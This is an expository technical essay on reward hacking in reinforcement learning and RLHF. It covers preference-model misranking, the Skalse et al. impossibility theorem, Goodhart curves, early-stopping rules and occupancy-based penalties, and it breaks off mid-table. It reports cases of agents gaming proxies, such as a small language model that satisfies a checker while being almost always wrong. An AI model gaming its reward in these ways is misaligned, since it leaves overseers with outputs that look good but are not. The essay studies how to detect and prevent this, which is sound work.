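A Bradley-Terry reward model can rank responses wrongly even when most judgments of every pair are right. Suppose response A is better than B and B is better than C, but A's advantage over either takes careful checking, while B's advantage over C is obvious. In 100 comparisons of each pair, A beats B 52 times, A beats C 52 times and B beats C 65 times, so the majority is correct for each pair. When all pairs appear equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their total wins, which are 104 for A, 113 for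 B and 83 for C. The reward model therefore puts B first, and a million comparisons with the same percentages would produce the same ranking. If the same judges compared A with B four times as often and the percentages stayed the same, the reward model would put A first.

In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) proves that such reversals can occur and traces them to uneven attention. In the model, the log-odds of a choice equal the true difference in reward multiplied by an attention factor, plus a default term for effects such as presentation order. If attention is equally weak on every pair, it only rescales the reward. If attention varies between pairs, a choice rate near 50% may mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way the judge missed. The Bradley-Terry formula treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

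A set of scores can fit the win rates if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. In the example, the log-odds are 0.08 for A over B and 0.62 for B over C, so A over C would need log-odds of 0.70. That is a win rate of 67%, but the observed rate is 52%.

Xing ran the test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two language models, and found a cyclic component too large to be sampling noise, so no single score per model fits those votes. The test doesn't identify the cause, since voters with different tastes could also produce the pattern.

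Pooling choices can also hide disagreement between judges. If half of them strongly prefer short answers and half strongly prefer long ones, the pooled choices split evenly, just as they would if nobody cared about length. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, reports a proof by Qin and others that pairwise choices can't identify such groups and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses. Errors in the learned reward can also reverse a bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a four-response example in which people's choices favor one group of responses, but the fitted reward gives that group the lower average score.

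A more flexible reward model would not fix this by itself. Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate reward, attention and default tendencies, so several incompatible rewards fit the same choices. Other measurements may help. In a separate dataset of perceptual judgements, he found that response times carried information, absent from the choices, about how large a difference was.

### Several imperfect sources

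An obvious remedy is to ask more people, or to combine people with AI judges and automatic tools. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how much this can help. In each of $K$ episodes, a policy produces a trajectory, and each of $M$ sources compares it with one from a fixed reference policy. An ideal judge would prefer the new trajectory with some probability. Each source's probability may differ from the ideal judge's, but its deviations over all episodes add up to at most $\omega$.

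Regret here is the shortfall, summed over episodes, in the probability that the ideal judge prefers the policy's trajectory to the reference. When the dynamics are known, their algorithm achieves regret of order

$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega,$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and the complexity of the reward. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the larger of these two terms in the worst case. With 10,000 episodes, going from 4 sources to 100 cuts the first term from 50 to 10. If each source is off by one percentage point per episode, $\omega$ is 100 and the extra sources barely matter.

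An example with two actions proves the floor. The ideal judge prefers one action to the reference with probability $1/2 + \omega/K$ and the other with probability $1/2$, while every source answers by tossing a fair coin. The sources stay within their budget because they deviate from the ideal judge by $\omega/K$, and only when the agent takes the better action. Their answers contain no information about which action is better. Whatever the agent does and however many answers it sees, its regret is at least $\omega/2$ in one of the two possible cases.

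An algorithm that treats the labels as unbiased can have regret far above the floor. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which an algorithm that pools all labels and allows only for random noise has regret of order $\omega\sqrt{K}$. With 10,000 episodes and $\omega = 10$, that is on the order of 1,000, compared with a floor on the order of 10. Their own algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to episodes where its estimates are uncertain.

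If judges have a persistent bias, such as always favouring confident answers a little too much, $\omega$ grows in proportion to $K$, and the average loss per episode may never fall. The lower bound describes the worst case, in which all the sources err together. In other cases, opposite biases could partly cancel out. The upper bound assumes a known link function, a single ideal judge, and a limit on $\omega$ set in advance. The algorithm also gets fresh labels for every new policy, whereas a reward model trained once on a fixed dataset does not.

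### Aims that no reward function expresses

All of these results assume that a true reward exists and concern how badly a learner can misjudge it. A more basic objection is that, for some aims, no reward function would be right. The rewards in the last section each assign a single number to a transition, which limits the aims they can express.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward. A reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for all others is enough. But this requires already knowing the right policy, and it doesn't rank the imperfect policies that training is likely to produce. Skalse and Abate therefore ask when a reward can reproduce a whole ranking of policies.

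A single reward can express an aim that combines several objectives only when the aim ranks policies by a weighted sum of those objectives. Suppose one action gives 1 to Ann and 0 to Bob, another does the reverse, and we want to maximise the smaller of their two expected amounts. Choosing between the actions with equal probability gives each person 0.5 on average, while always taking the same action leaves one of them with 0, so the random policy is better than either fixed policy. Under any single reward, however, the random policy's expected return is the average of the fixed policies' returns, so it can't beat them both.

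Outside some degenerate cases, a scalar Markovian reward also cannot express lexicographic aims, such as "be safe, and among equally safe policies be fast", or the aim of maximising one objective subject to a minimum level of another. Skalse and Abate prove similar limits for aversion to risk in the total return, and for what they call modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could have done, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state".

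Another kind of example comes from temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on behaviour over time. One such requirement is to press a button only finitely many times. With a penalty of 1 per press and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that presses ten times at the start and then stops loses about 9.6. An agent that waits 500 steps and then presses forever loses only about 0.7, even though it is the one that breaks the rule. Changing the penalty doesn't help, because the rule is entirely about the distant future, which counts for almost nothing after discounting. Rewards can also express things that temporal logic can't. A temporal-logic formula is either satisfied or not, so it can't rank A above B and B above C.

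Some of these limits matter less for a chat model that gives a single answer, because its reward can depend on the entire response, including the order of events within it. But the example of Ann and Bob needs only one step, and it applies to any model that serves people with conflicting interests.

A reward that expresses an aim imperfectly may still be good enough if a policy that maximises it loses only a limited amount by the original standard. Sometimes such a reward exists. In a finite environment, for example, a large enough weight on safety gives a reward whose optimal policies are exactly the lexicographically optimal ones. However, the weight needed depends on the environment, and the reward still misranks some other policies.

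No general theorem establishes how good such approximations are, and the example of Ann and Bob shows that any such theorem would need restrictions. If a reward favours either action, its optimal policy leaves one person with nothing. If it favours neither, every policy is optimal, including the two worst. In that case, a KL penalty towards a reference policy that chooses at random would make the random policy the only optimum, but the fairness would come from the reference policy, not the reward.

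## Why almost every imperfect proxy can be hacked

Suppose that a true reward exists and that the proxy simplifies it by leaving out minor features or treating similar outcomes as equal. The proxy might still be safe to optimise if no change of policy could raise proxy return while lowering true return. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises this condition and proves that it almost never holds.

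They call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies $\Pi$ if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. For a true reward $R$ and a proxy $\hat R$, this means that $\Pi$ contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\hat R}(\pi') > J_{\hat R}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_R(\pi') < J_R(\pi).$$

If there is no such pair, the two rewards are unhackable.

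In a one-step problem, suppose actions A, B and C have true rewards of 3, 2 and 1 and proxy rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Switching from A to B raises the proxy return from 2 to 3 but lowers the true return from 3 to 2, so the rewards are hackable. Switching from C to A or B still raises both returns.

Ties in proxy return don't count as hacking. With proxy rewards of 3, 2 and 2 for A, B and C, switching from B to C lowers the true reward by one but leaves the proxy return unchanged. The agent might still make this switch by chance, but Skalse considers that much less worrying than a loss of true reward that raises the proxy return. If the agent must always take the same action, this proxy is unhackable, even though it gives B and C the same reward.

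Skalse and colleagues also describe a household robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. The robot can raise its proxy reward only by cleaning more of the two rewarded rooms, which adds at least 1 in true value, and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot can raise its proxy reward by cleaning the attic instead of the bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more together. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively. It becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because cleaning the attic and bedroom then earns more proxy reward than cleaning the kitchen alone but is worth less.

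None of these simplifications is safe once the agent can randomise. When the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom, a robot that always cleans just the kitchen gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. If it instead cleans just the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, its proxy reward rises to 0.5 and its true reward falls to 0.5. Under the proxy (3, 2, 2), an agent that switches from always taking B to taking A 30% of the time and C 70% of the time raises its proxy return from 2 to 2.3 but lowers its true return from 2 to 1.6.

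### The impossibility theorem

A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy with nearly the same action probabilities. A reward is trivial on a set if every policy in the set has the same return. Skalse and colleagues prove that on any set containing an open set, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the set the same way. The theorem holds for any transition probabilities, as long as there are finitely many states and actions and every state is reachable.

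The proof, like that of the policy-ordering theorem, relies on expected return being linear in the occupancy measure. If a change of policy shifts the occupancy measure by $v$, the true return changes by $v \cdot R$ and the proxy return by $v \cdot \hat R$. The possible shifts lie in a linear subspace with $|S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Let $r$ and $\hat r$ be the projections of $R$ and $\hat R$ onto this subspace. Only these projections affect how the rewards rank policies.

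If $\hat r$ is a positive multiple of $r$, the two rewards rank all policies alike. If it isn't, consider the direction

$$v = \frac{\hat r}{|\hat r|} - \frac{r}{|r|}.$$

Writing $\theta$ for the angle between $r$ and $\hat r$, we get

$$v \cdot \hat r = |\hat r|\,(1 - \cos\theta) > 0, \qquad v \cdot r = -|r|\,(1 - \cos\theta) < 0.$$

A step in this direction raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

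The theorem requires an open set of policies to ensure that such a step is possible. Every policy in an open set gives each action positive probability, so all the probabilities can be adjusted up or down. A small enough step from the policy's occupancy measure, in any direction within the flat space, leads to the occupancy measure of another policy in the set. Dividing each entry $\eta(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ recovers the new policy's action probabilities.

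Suppose actions A, B and C have true rewards (3, 2, 1) and proxy rewards (3, 2, 2), so the angle is 30 degrees. Starting from a policy that takes each action a third of the time, an agent can shift ten percentage points of probability away from B, with three going to A and seven to C. This raises the proxy return by 0.03 and lowers the true return by 0.04.

A plain-language summary of the paper *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* gives a shorter argument for agents that can flip a weighted coin at the start to choose between two policies and then commit to the result. Two non-trivial unhackable rewards must share a best policy and a worst policy. If the coin chooses between these, expected return rises steadily from lowest to highest under both rewards as the chance of choosing the best policy rises from 0 to 1. Any other policy therefore has the same expected return as the coin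 flip at some weighting under the true reward, and at some weighting under the proxy. If these weightings differ, a coin weighted halfway between them is better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other, so the pair is hackable. The weightings must therefore be the same for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies identically.

Outside reinforcement learning, a coarse measure can be safe in this sense. A thermometer that displays whole degrees never shows a higher number in the colder of two rooms. A reward function can't round off expected return like this, because expected returns are averages, and a policy that randomizes between two outcomes can produce any average between them.

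Excluding bad policies doesn't prevent hacking either. The theorem also covers the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy return, the set of nearly deterministic policies, and the set of policies close to a given reference policy. Suppose an agent with the proxy (3, 2, 2) takes A 90% of the time and B 10%. If it switches to A 91% and C 9%, the proxy return rises from 2.90 to 2.91 while the true return falls from 2.90 to 2.82.

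### Finite sets of policies

If an agent can use only finitely many policies, a safe but imperfect proxy usually exists. Skalse and colleagues prove this by gradually changing the true reward into its negative. By the end, every strict preference between policies has reversed, so at some point two policies tie for the first time. The reward at that point is unhackable because no preference has reversed yet, but it has a tie that the true reward lacks. Raising the reward of C from 1 to 2 in the three-action problem creates such a tie.

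This argument fails if all the policies tie at once, because the resulting reward is trivial. The original theorem required only that at least two policies have different occupancy measures. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026) corrects this condition to require that the policies' occupancy measures not all lie on one line.

Three policies that choose A 0%, 50% and 100% of the time, and otherwise choose B, lie on one line. If any two of them earn the same expected reward, A and B must have the same reward, so all three tie. Every proxy therefore ranks these policies correctly, ranks them backwards or doesn't distinguish them. The trivial rewards, which make all the policies tie, form a wall between the true reward and its negative, and every path between the two has to cross it. If three policies don't lie on one line, a trivial reward has to satisfy two independent equations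 instead of one, so the trivial rewards no longer form a wall and a path can go around them.

The correction is minor, since most sets of policies easily meet the new condition. The finite-set theorem has limited practical use in any case. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* attributes the result to tiny changes in the reward that leave it almost the same on the chosen policies, and says it is unlikely to help much in practice. The theorem also allows few simplifications. In an environment with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found that a non-trivial proxy could safely tie only two of the four deterministic policies at a time, and which two depended on the true ranking. A language model that samples its responses also isn't confined to a small list of policies, since training can adjust its probabilities by tiny amounts.

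### Wrong models of the environment

An agent with the right reward can still mispredict the results of its actions. Many systems plan with a world model, which is a learned model that predicts the next state after each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two transition models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders under the same reward.

Suppose routes A, B and C get a driver to work on time with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and a world model assigns C a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.5. The model still ranks the routes correctly. But if the driver switches from always taking B to taking A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, the model predicts that the chance of arriving on time will rise from 0.80 to 0.82, when it actually falls to 0.74.

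The paper proves that on any set of policies containing an open set, two non-trivial transition models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically. The proof for rewards doesn't work for transition models, because return is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. The new proof instead compares gradients, since the models are exploitable if some small change to a policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. If the gradients point the same way throughout an open set, the two rankings must be identical everywhere, because return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. The theorem about rewards follows as a special case.

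Gradients also extend the argument to a case the original theorem doesn't cover. A large language model has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible responses, so the policies it can represent form a thin slice of all policies, and that slice doesn't contain the open set the theorem requires. However, if the gradients of true and proxy return with respect to the parameters are both non-zero at some point and don't point in the same direction, a small change in the parameters can raise the proxy return and lower the true return.

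The analogy between rewards and transition models is only partial. Any exploitable pair of transition models can be turned into a hackable pair of rewards by using the difference between the two policies' occupancy measures as the second reward, but the reverse isn't always possible. If rewards depend only on the action and the policies ignore the state, errors about where actions lead can't affect any policy's return, while an error in the reward can still reverse the ranking of two policies.

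There is also no matching theorem for finite sets of policies. The paper's counterexample has two states, equally likely at the start, in each of which one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. One policy always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and one does so in only one of the states. Every transition model ranks these three policies the same way, so no safe model ranks them differently from the real environment. This failure of the theorem is harmless, since there is nothing to exploit. The paper leaves open which tasks and finite sets of policies allow a safe model with a different ranking.

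The paper also defines a graded version, in which a reversal counts only if both models give the two policies returns that differ by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the two models never differ by more than $\delta$ in the probability they give to any set of next states. Writing $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, no reversal can exceed

$$h - \frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\,\delta}.$$

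With an error of 1%, this bound is about 0.8 out of a maximum return of 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$, and about 50 out of 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The bound is tight, so an error that reduces the return only slightly over a short horizon can reduce it greatly over a long one.

### Whether training finds the harmful change

The impossibility theorem proves that a harmful policy change exists, but training may never produce it. For example, under the proxy (3, 2, 2), the best action is A, which is also best under the true reward. An agent that reaches the proxy's optimum therefore loses no true reward, even though the rewards are hackable.

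The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies with high true reward and low proxy reward. For example, a policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would make a dishwashing reward hackable, even though, as Skalse and colleagues note, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They describe their definition as arguably too strict, and cite experiments by Pan and others in which optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the requirement "clearly too restrictive" and define hacking relative to a base policy instead.

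Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when training itself produces the harmful change. They study an automatic checker that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of responses it accepts and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The proxy return is $p$ and the true return is $p(1-q)$, so the true return falls while the proxy return rises when

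$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt} > 0.$$

If 60% of responses pass and 30% of those are wrong, 42% of all responses pass and are correct. If training raises the pass rate to 70% and the share of passing responses that are wrong to 35%, that figure rises to 45.5%. If the wrong share reaches 45% instead, the figure falls to 38.5%.

In simulated one-step problems, the outcome of training varied with the share of accepted responses that were wrong at the start. When that share was 10%, correctness rose throughout the recorded run. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout, although the impossibility theorem applies equally to all three cases.

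Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. By the end of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made the hack easy to find by giving each prompt a hint with the right final digits and a wrong beginning, and by including hacks in 30% of the demonstrations used to prepare the model. The experiment shows that ordinary training can take a harmful path when one is readily available, but it doesn't measure how often such paths arise in practice.

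Skalse and colleagues conclude from their theorem that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized". They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. The advice is sensible, but the theorem supports only the claim that learned rewards are hackable. Whether optimising one is safe depends on how likely training is to find a harmful change, how much that change would reduce the true reward, and whether the proxy gets repaired. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that even a proxy that produces very poor policies may need corrections on only a few transitions.

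Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals in which the true returns differ by less than some tolerance. The worst-case regret from the first section goes further by measuring the largest loss, including losses from changes that leave the proxy return the same. For true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, five proxies compare as follows:

| Proxy rewards for A, B and C | Hackable? | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
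| 3, 2, 1.01 | Yes | 0.0025 |
| 3, 2, 2 | Yes | 0.5 |
| 2, 3, 1 | Yes | 0.75 |
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | 1 |
| 5, 5, 5 | No | 1 |

The only unhackable proxy in the table is the constant one, which contains no information about what anyone wants. An almost perfect proxy and a completely reversed one are both hackable, so an engineer choosing between reward models needs to measure how much true reward optimizing each one could lose.

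## How far a proxy can be optimised before true reward falls

Suppose actions A, B and C have proxy rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1 and true rewards of 0, 1 and 0.2. The proxy reward is correct for A, but it is slightly higher for C than for B even though B is much better. A softmax policy picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{k\hat R}$, where $\hat R$ is the action's proxy reward and the inverse temperature $k$ sets how hard the policy optimises the proxy.

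| $k$ | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 3% | 41% | 56% | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0% | 27% | 73% | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 1.00 | 0.21 |

At first, optimisation mostly removes A, which improves both returns. Once A is almost gone, the policy can raise the proxy return only by replacing B with C. Between $k = 3$ and $k = 50$ it gains 0.07 of proxy return and loses 0.32 of true return. This rise and fall in true return is the usual picture of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

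*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a general version, which it calls Goldilocks' law. However few bits of information a designer gives about the true reward, some proxy lets a sufficiently constrained agent improve on present performance. But unless the number of bits is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy causes a catastrophe. An engineer also needs to know when to stop optimising, and there are two main proposals for working that out.

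### Why true reward turns down

Karwowski and colleagues explain the turn with the geometry of occupancy measures. In the three-action problem, the flat-faced solid from the first section is a triangle. Its corners represent the policies of always taking A, always taking B and always taking C. Training roughly follows the path of steepest ascent, moving in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest.

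That path starts at the centre of the triangle and runs straight in the direction of the proxy until the probability of A reaches zero. The policy then takes B 47% of the time and C 53%, and its true return has risen from 0.40 to 0.58. Probabilities can't be negative, so the path turns and follows the side of the triangle towards C, and the true return falls to 0.2.

The change in true return on the first stretch depends on the projected angle $\theta$ from the impossibility proof. This angle belongs to the STARC family of distances. If $\theta$ is below 90 degrees, the true return rises until the path meets a face. In the example, $\theta$ is 54 degrees.

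When the path reaches a face, it continues in the direction of the proxy's projection onto that face. The true return can then fall only if $\theta$ is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face. In the example, that angle is only 5 degrees because the path is almost perpendicular to the side of the triangle it hits. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy return gained per unit of distance never increases from one stretch of a steepest-ascent path to the next. Late in training, the path therefore meets faces at angles closer to perpendicular, and the true return is more likely to start falling.

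To see how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true return, they sampled grid worlds, cliff walks, random environments with up to 512 states, and tree-shaped environments. For each environment they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending the two in different proportions. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the 30,400 resulting data points, the true return fell after an earlier peak.

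That figure counts every drop, however small, and depends on the mix of environments and proxies, so it is weak evidence of how often a reward model for a chat system would produce a drop. The experiments support the geometric account only weakly. In a follow-up on 1,000 random environments, the correlation between the projected angle and the size of the drop was 0.29, so the angle accounted for about 8% of the variation. More distant proxies also tended to reach their peak earlier, with a correlation of −0.34. The number of states made no clear difference.

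### Stopping before the turn

If an engineer knows an upper bound on $\theta$, the geometry gives a stopping rule. Training produces a sequence of policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \ldots$, and $\hat r$ is the projected proxy from the last section. Karwowski and colleagues prove that some reward within $\theta$ of the proxy would fall on the next step exactly when

$$\frac{J_{\hat R}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\hat R}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, \lVert \hat r \rVert.$$

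The left side is the proxy return gained per unit of distance. The rule is to stop the first time it drops below the right side. (The paper's pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round.)

In the example, the right side is 0.63. The first stretch gains 0.78 per unit of distance and the second gains 0.07. The rule therefore stops training at the side of the triangle, where the true return is 0.58, the highest on the path.

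With a valid bound on $\theta$, the true return never falls during the steps the rule allows. If the gain per unit of distance also never increases during training, no policy in the sequence has a better worst-case return, over all the rewards within the bound, than the one where the rule stops. Without this property, an optimiser may stop at a worse point but still avoids a drop. If the bound on $\theta$ is too small, the true return can fall as far as it would without any stopping rule.

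The rule has to protect against every reward function within the bound, including many under which the true return would have kept rising. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C were 0, 0.2 and 1. This reward function is 44 degrees from the proxy, so it is also within a 54-degree bound. The rule would stop at the same point, with a true return of 0.62, although continuing to C would have given a return of 1.

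Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in the same environments, where they knew both the proxy and the true reward. It prevented every drop, but the average loss of true reward ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the environment. In the random environments the median loss was only about 0.1%. In the cliff walks, a quarter of runs lost more than 71%.

Plain optimisation caused no drop in true reward in four-fifths of cases, so much of the loss from stopping early was unnecessary. Among the cases with a drop, a line fitted to the results puts the break-even point at a drop of about a fifth of the achievable range. For smaller drops, stopping early lost more true reward on average than it saved, although the line explains only 23% of the variation. The early-stopping rule therefore suits settings where any decline is unacceptable and makes less sense where a small decline would do little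 harm.

The paper also states a limit on the regret of a policy found by steepest ascent. With both rewards scaled to unit length, the limit is the largest distance between any two occupancy measures, minus $\cos\theta$ times the distance between the first and last policies. The proof treats the whole path as if it ran parallel to the proxy, which is true only until the path reaches the first face. In the three-action example, the limit holds at the stopping point, but if training continues to C, the regret is 1.07, which exceeds the stated limit of 0.94.

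Karwowski and colleagues suggest also using the rule to decide when to collect more information. Whenever the next step could lower some plausible true reward, the engineer pauses training to collect better feedback, which improves the proxy and tightens the bound on $\theta$, and then resumes. They prove that this procedure ends at the true optimum if the bound shrinks to zero. The engineer would need expensive human judgement only when the remaining uncertainty affects the next step.

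### Staying close to a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues base their definition of a proxy on how people choose proxies. A traffic engineer, for example, might reward average speed because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary human driving. The definition therefore requires only that a proxy have a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. The proxy can still be very wrong about states and actions that the reference policy never visits.

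Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. This is much more lenient than the definition in the last section. The proxy (3, 2, 2) from that section no longer counts as hackable, because its optimal policy is also optimal for the true reward.

A proxy can be hacked even if it correlates strongly with true quality, as a three-output example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* illustrates. The outputs have true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and proxy scores of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reference policy produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The correlation between proxy and quality is 0.88 because the third output, which has the lowest quality but the highest proxy score, is rare. A policy that maximises the proxy always produces the third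 output, so average quality falls from 0.74 to 0.40.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in true return. Let $\mu_\pi$ be the occupancy measure of $\pi$, rescaled to sum to 1, with returns rescaled in the same way. Let $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\hat R}$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. If $\pi$ only does things that the reference policy sometimes does, then

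$$\frac{J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J_{\hat R}(\pi) - J_{\hat R}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\sigma_{\hat R}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,a)} - 1\right].$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is 0 if the two are identical, and 49 if the policy always produces an output that the reference produces 2% of the time.

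The proof splits the standardised proxy into $\rho$ times the standardised true reward, plus a remainder. Under the reference policy, the remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance $1-\rho^2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a policy with chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ from the reference policy can raise the remainder's average by at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond that amount must come from an increase in the true reward.

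In the three-output example, the bound guarantees that a policy that always gives the first output gains at least 0.55 standard deviations of true quality, and the policy actually gains 1.00. For a policy that always gives the third output, the bound allows a loss of up to 2.39 standard deviations, and the actual loss is 2.19.

The same formula limits how large N can safely be in best-of-N. For continuous scores, the chi-squared divergence of best-of-N from the reference policy is $(N-1)^2/(2N-1)$. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the bound guarantees an improvement when the correlation $\rho$ is above 0.42 for best-of-4, 0.76 for best-of-16, and 0.93 for best-of-100.

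These thresholds cover the worst case. If true reward and error are independent and both normal, true reward keeps rising with $N$ at any positive correlation between the proxy and true reward. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how errors with a heavier tail than the true reward can make further optimisation useless or harmful.

The training objective that follows from the bound is the proxy return minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda = \sigma_{\hat R}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The bound is zero for the reference policy, so a policy that reaches the maximum of this objective can't have a lower true return than the reference, provided $\rho$ is correct. It may not improve on the reference, though, because for every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy would improve both returns but the bound never rises above zero.

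### Why penalise occupancy

The usual RLHF penalty, unlike this one, uses KL divergence and compares action probabilities rather than occupancy measures.

Comparing policies by their action probabilities can miss large differences in long tasks, where small changes in behaviour accumulate. Suppose an agent starts in a good state, the discount factor is 0.99, and at each step the agent has a 1% chance of leaving that state for good. It spends about half its discounted time there. If the chance of leaving rises to 2%, that share falls to about a third, although the agent's action probabilities have barely changed. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar example to prove that, within a broad class of penalties based only on action probabilities, none can guarantee that true reward won't fall.

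For a single-turn chat model, the two comparisons are equivalent, so only the choice of divergence matters. A response that has become 1,000 times as likely contributes about 7 to the average in the KL divergence and 999 to that in the chi-squared divergence. The chi-squared penalty is therefore much larger for responses that the reference policy almost never gives.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments where unrestricted optimisation led to hacking. In the traffic simulator, a controlled car stopped on the on-ramp and blocked the cars behind it, which let traffic on the highway go faster. The proxies in three other environments left out the political downsides of lockdowns, favoured cheap insulin over a patient's health, and rewarded a robot for standing in a sprinkler that made every tomato look watered. In the fifth environment, which used a chat model, a small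 reward model was the proxy and a much larger one stood in for the true reward. The table gives median true returns over five runs, and higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
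| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |

The occupancy penalty prevented hacking in the first four environments and beat the penalty on actions in each of them. In the traffic and glucose tasks, it closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward, but in the pandemic task it closed only 11%.

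The chat results were closer. When an AI judge compared the trained models with the reference model, the median win rate was 52.8% with the chi-squared penalty and 51.5% with KL. The difference in reliability was clearer, since one of the five KL runs ended with a win rate of 12%, while the lowest win rate among the chi-squared runs was 52%.

The experiments have an important weakness as evidence for practice because each penalty's results come from the penalty strength that gave the best true return. An engineer who can't measure true return can't choose the strength that way.

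### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn the bound into a contest. The agent chooses a policy, and an adversary then picks the reward that is worst for that policy among all those with correlation $\rho$ to the proxy. Write $g$ for the proxy gain over the reference policy, in standard deviations. The adversary's best choice has an exact formula, and the true improvement, again in standard deviations, is at least

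$$\rho\, g - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

This bound is tighter than the earlier one because the adversary can't use the part of the policy change that lies along the proxy. In the three-output example, the guaranteed gain from always giving the first output rises from 0.55 to 0.70. For always giving the third output, the bound is a loss of 2.19, which equals the true loss.

The tighter bound doesn't make any more policies provably safe, though, because both bounds are positive under the same condition: $g > 0$ and $g^2 > (1-\rho^2)\chi^2$. It does estimate the worst case more accurately, and so gives a different objective to train on.

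Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with Laidlaw's in the same five environments. The worst-case columns below are in standard deviations of the adversary's reward, with the reference policy at zero.

| Environment | True return: reference | True return: Laidlaw | True return: max-min | Worst case: Laidlaw | Worst case: max-min |
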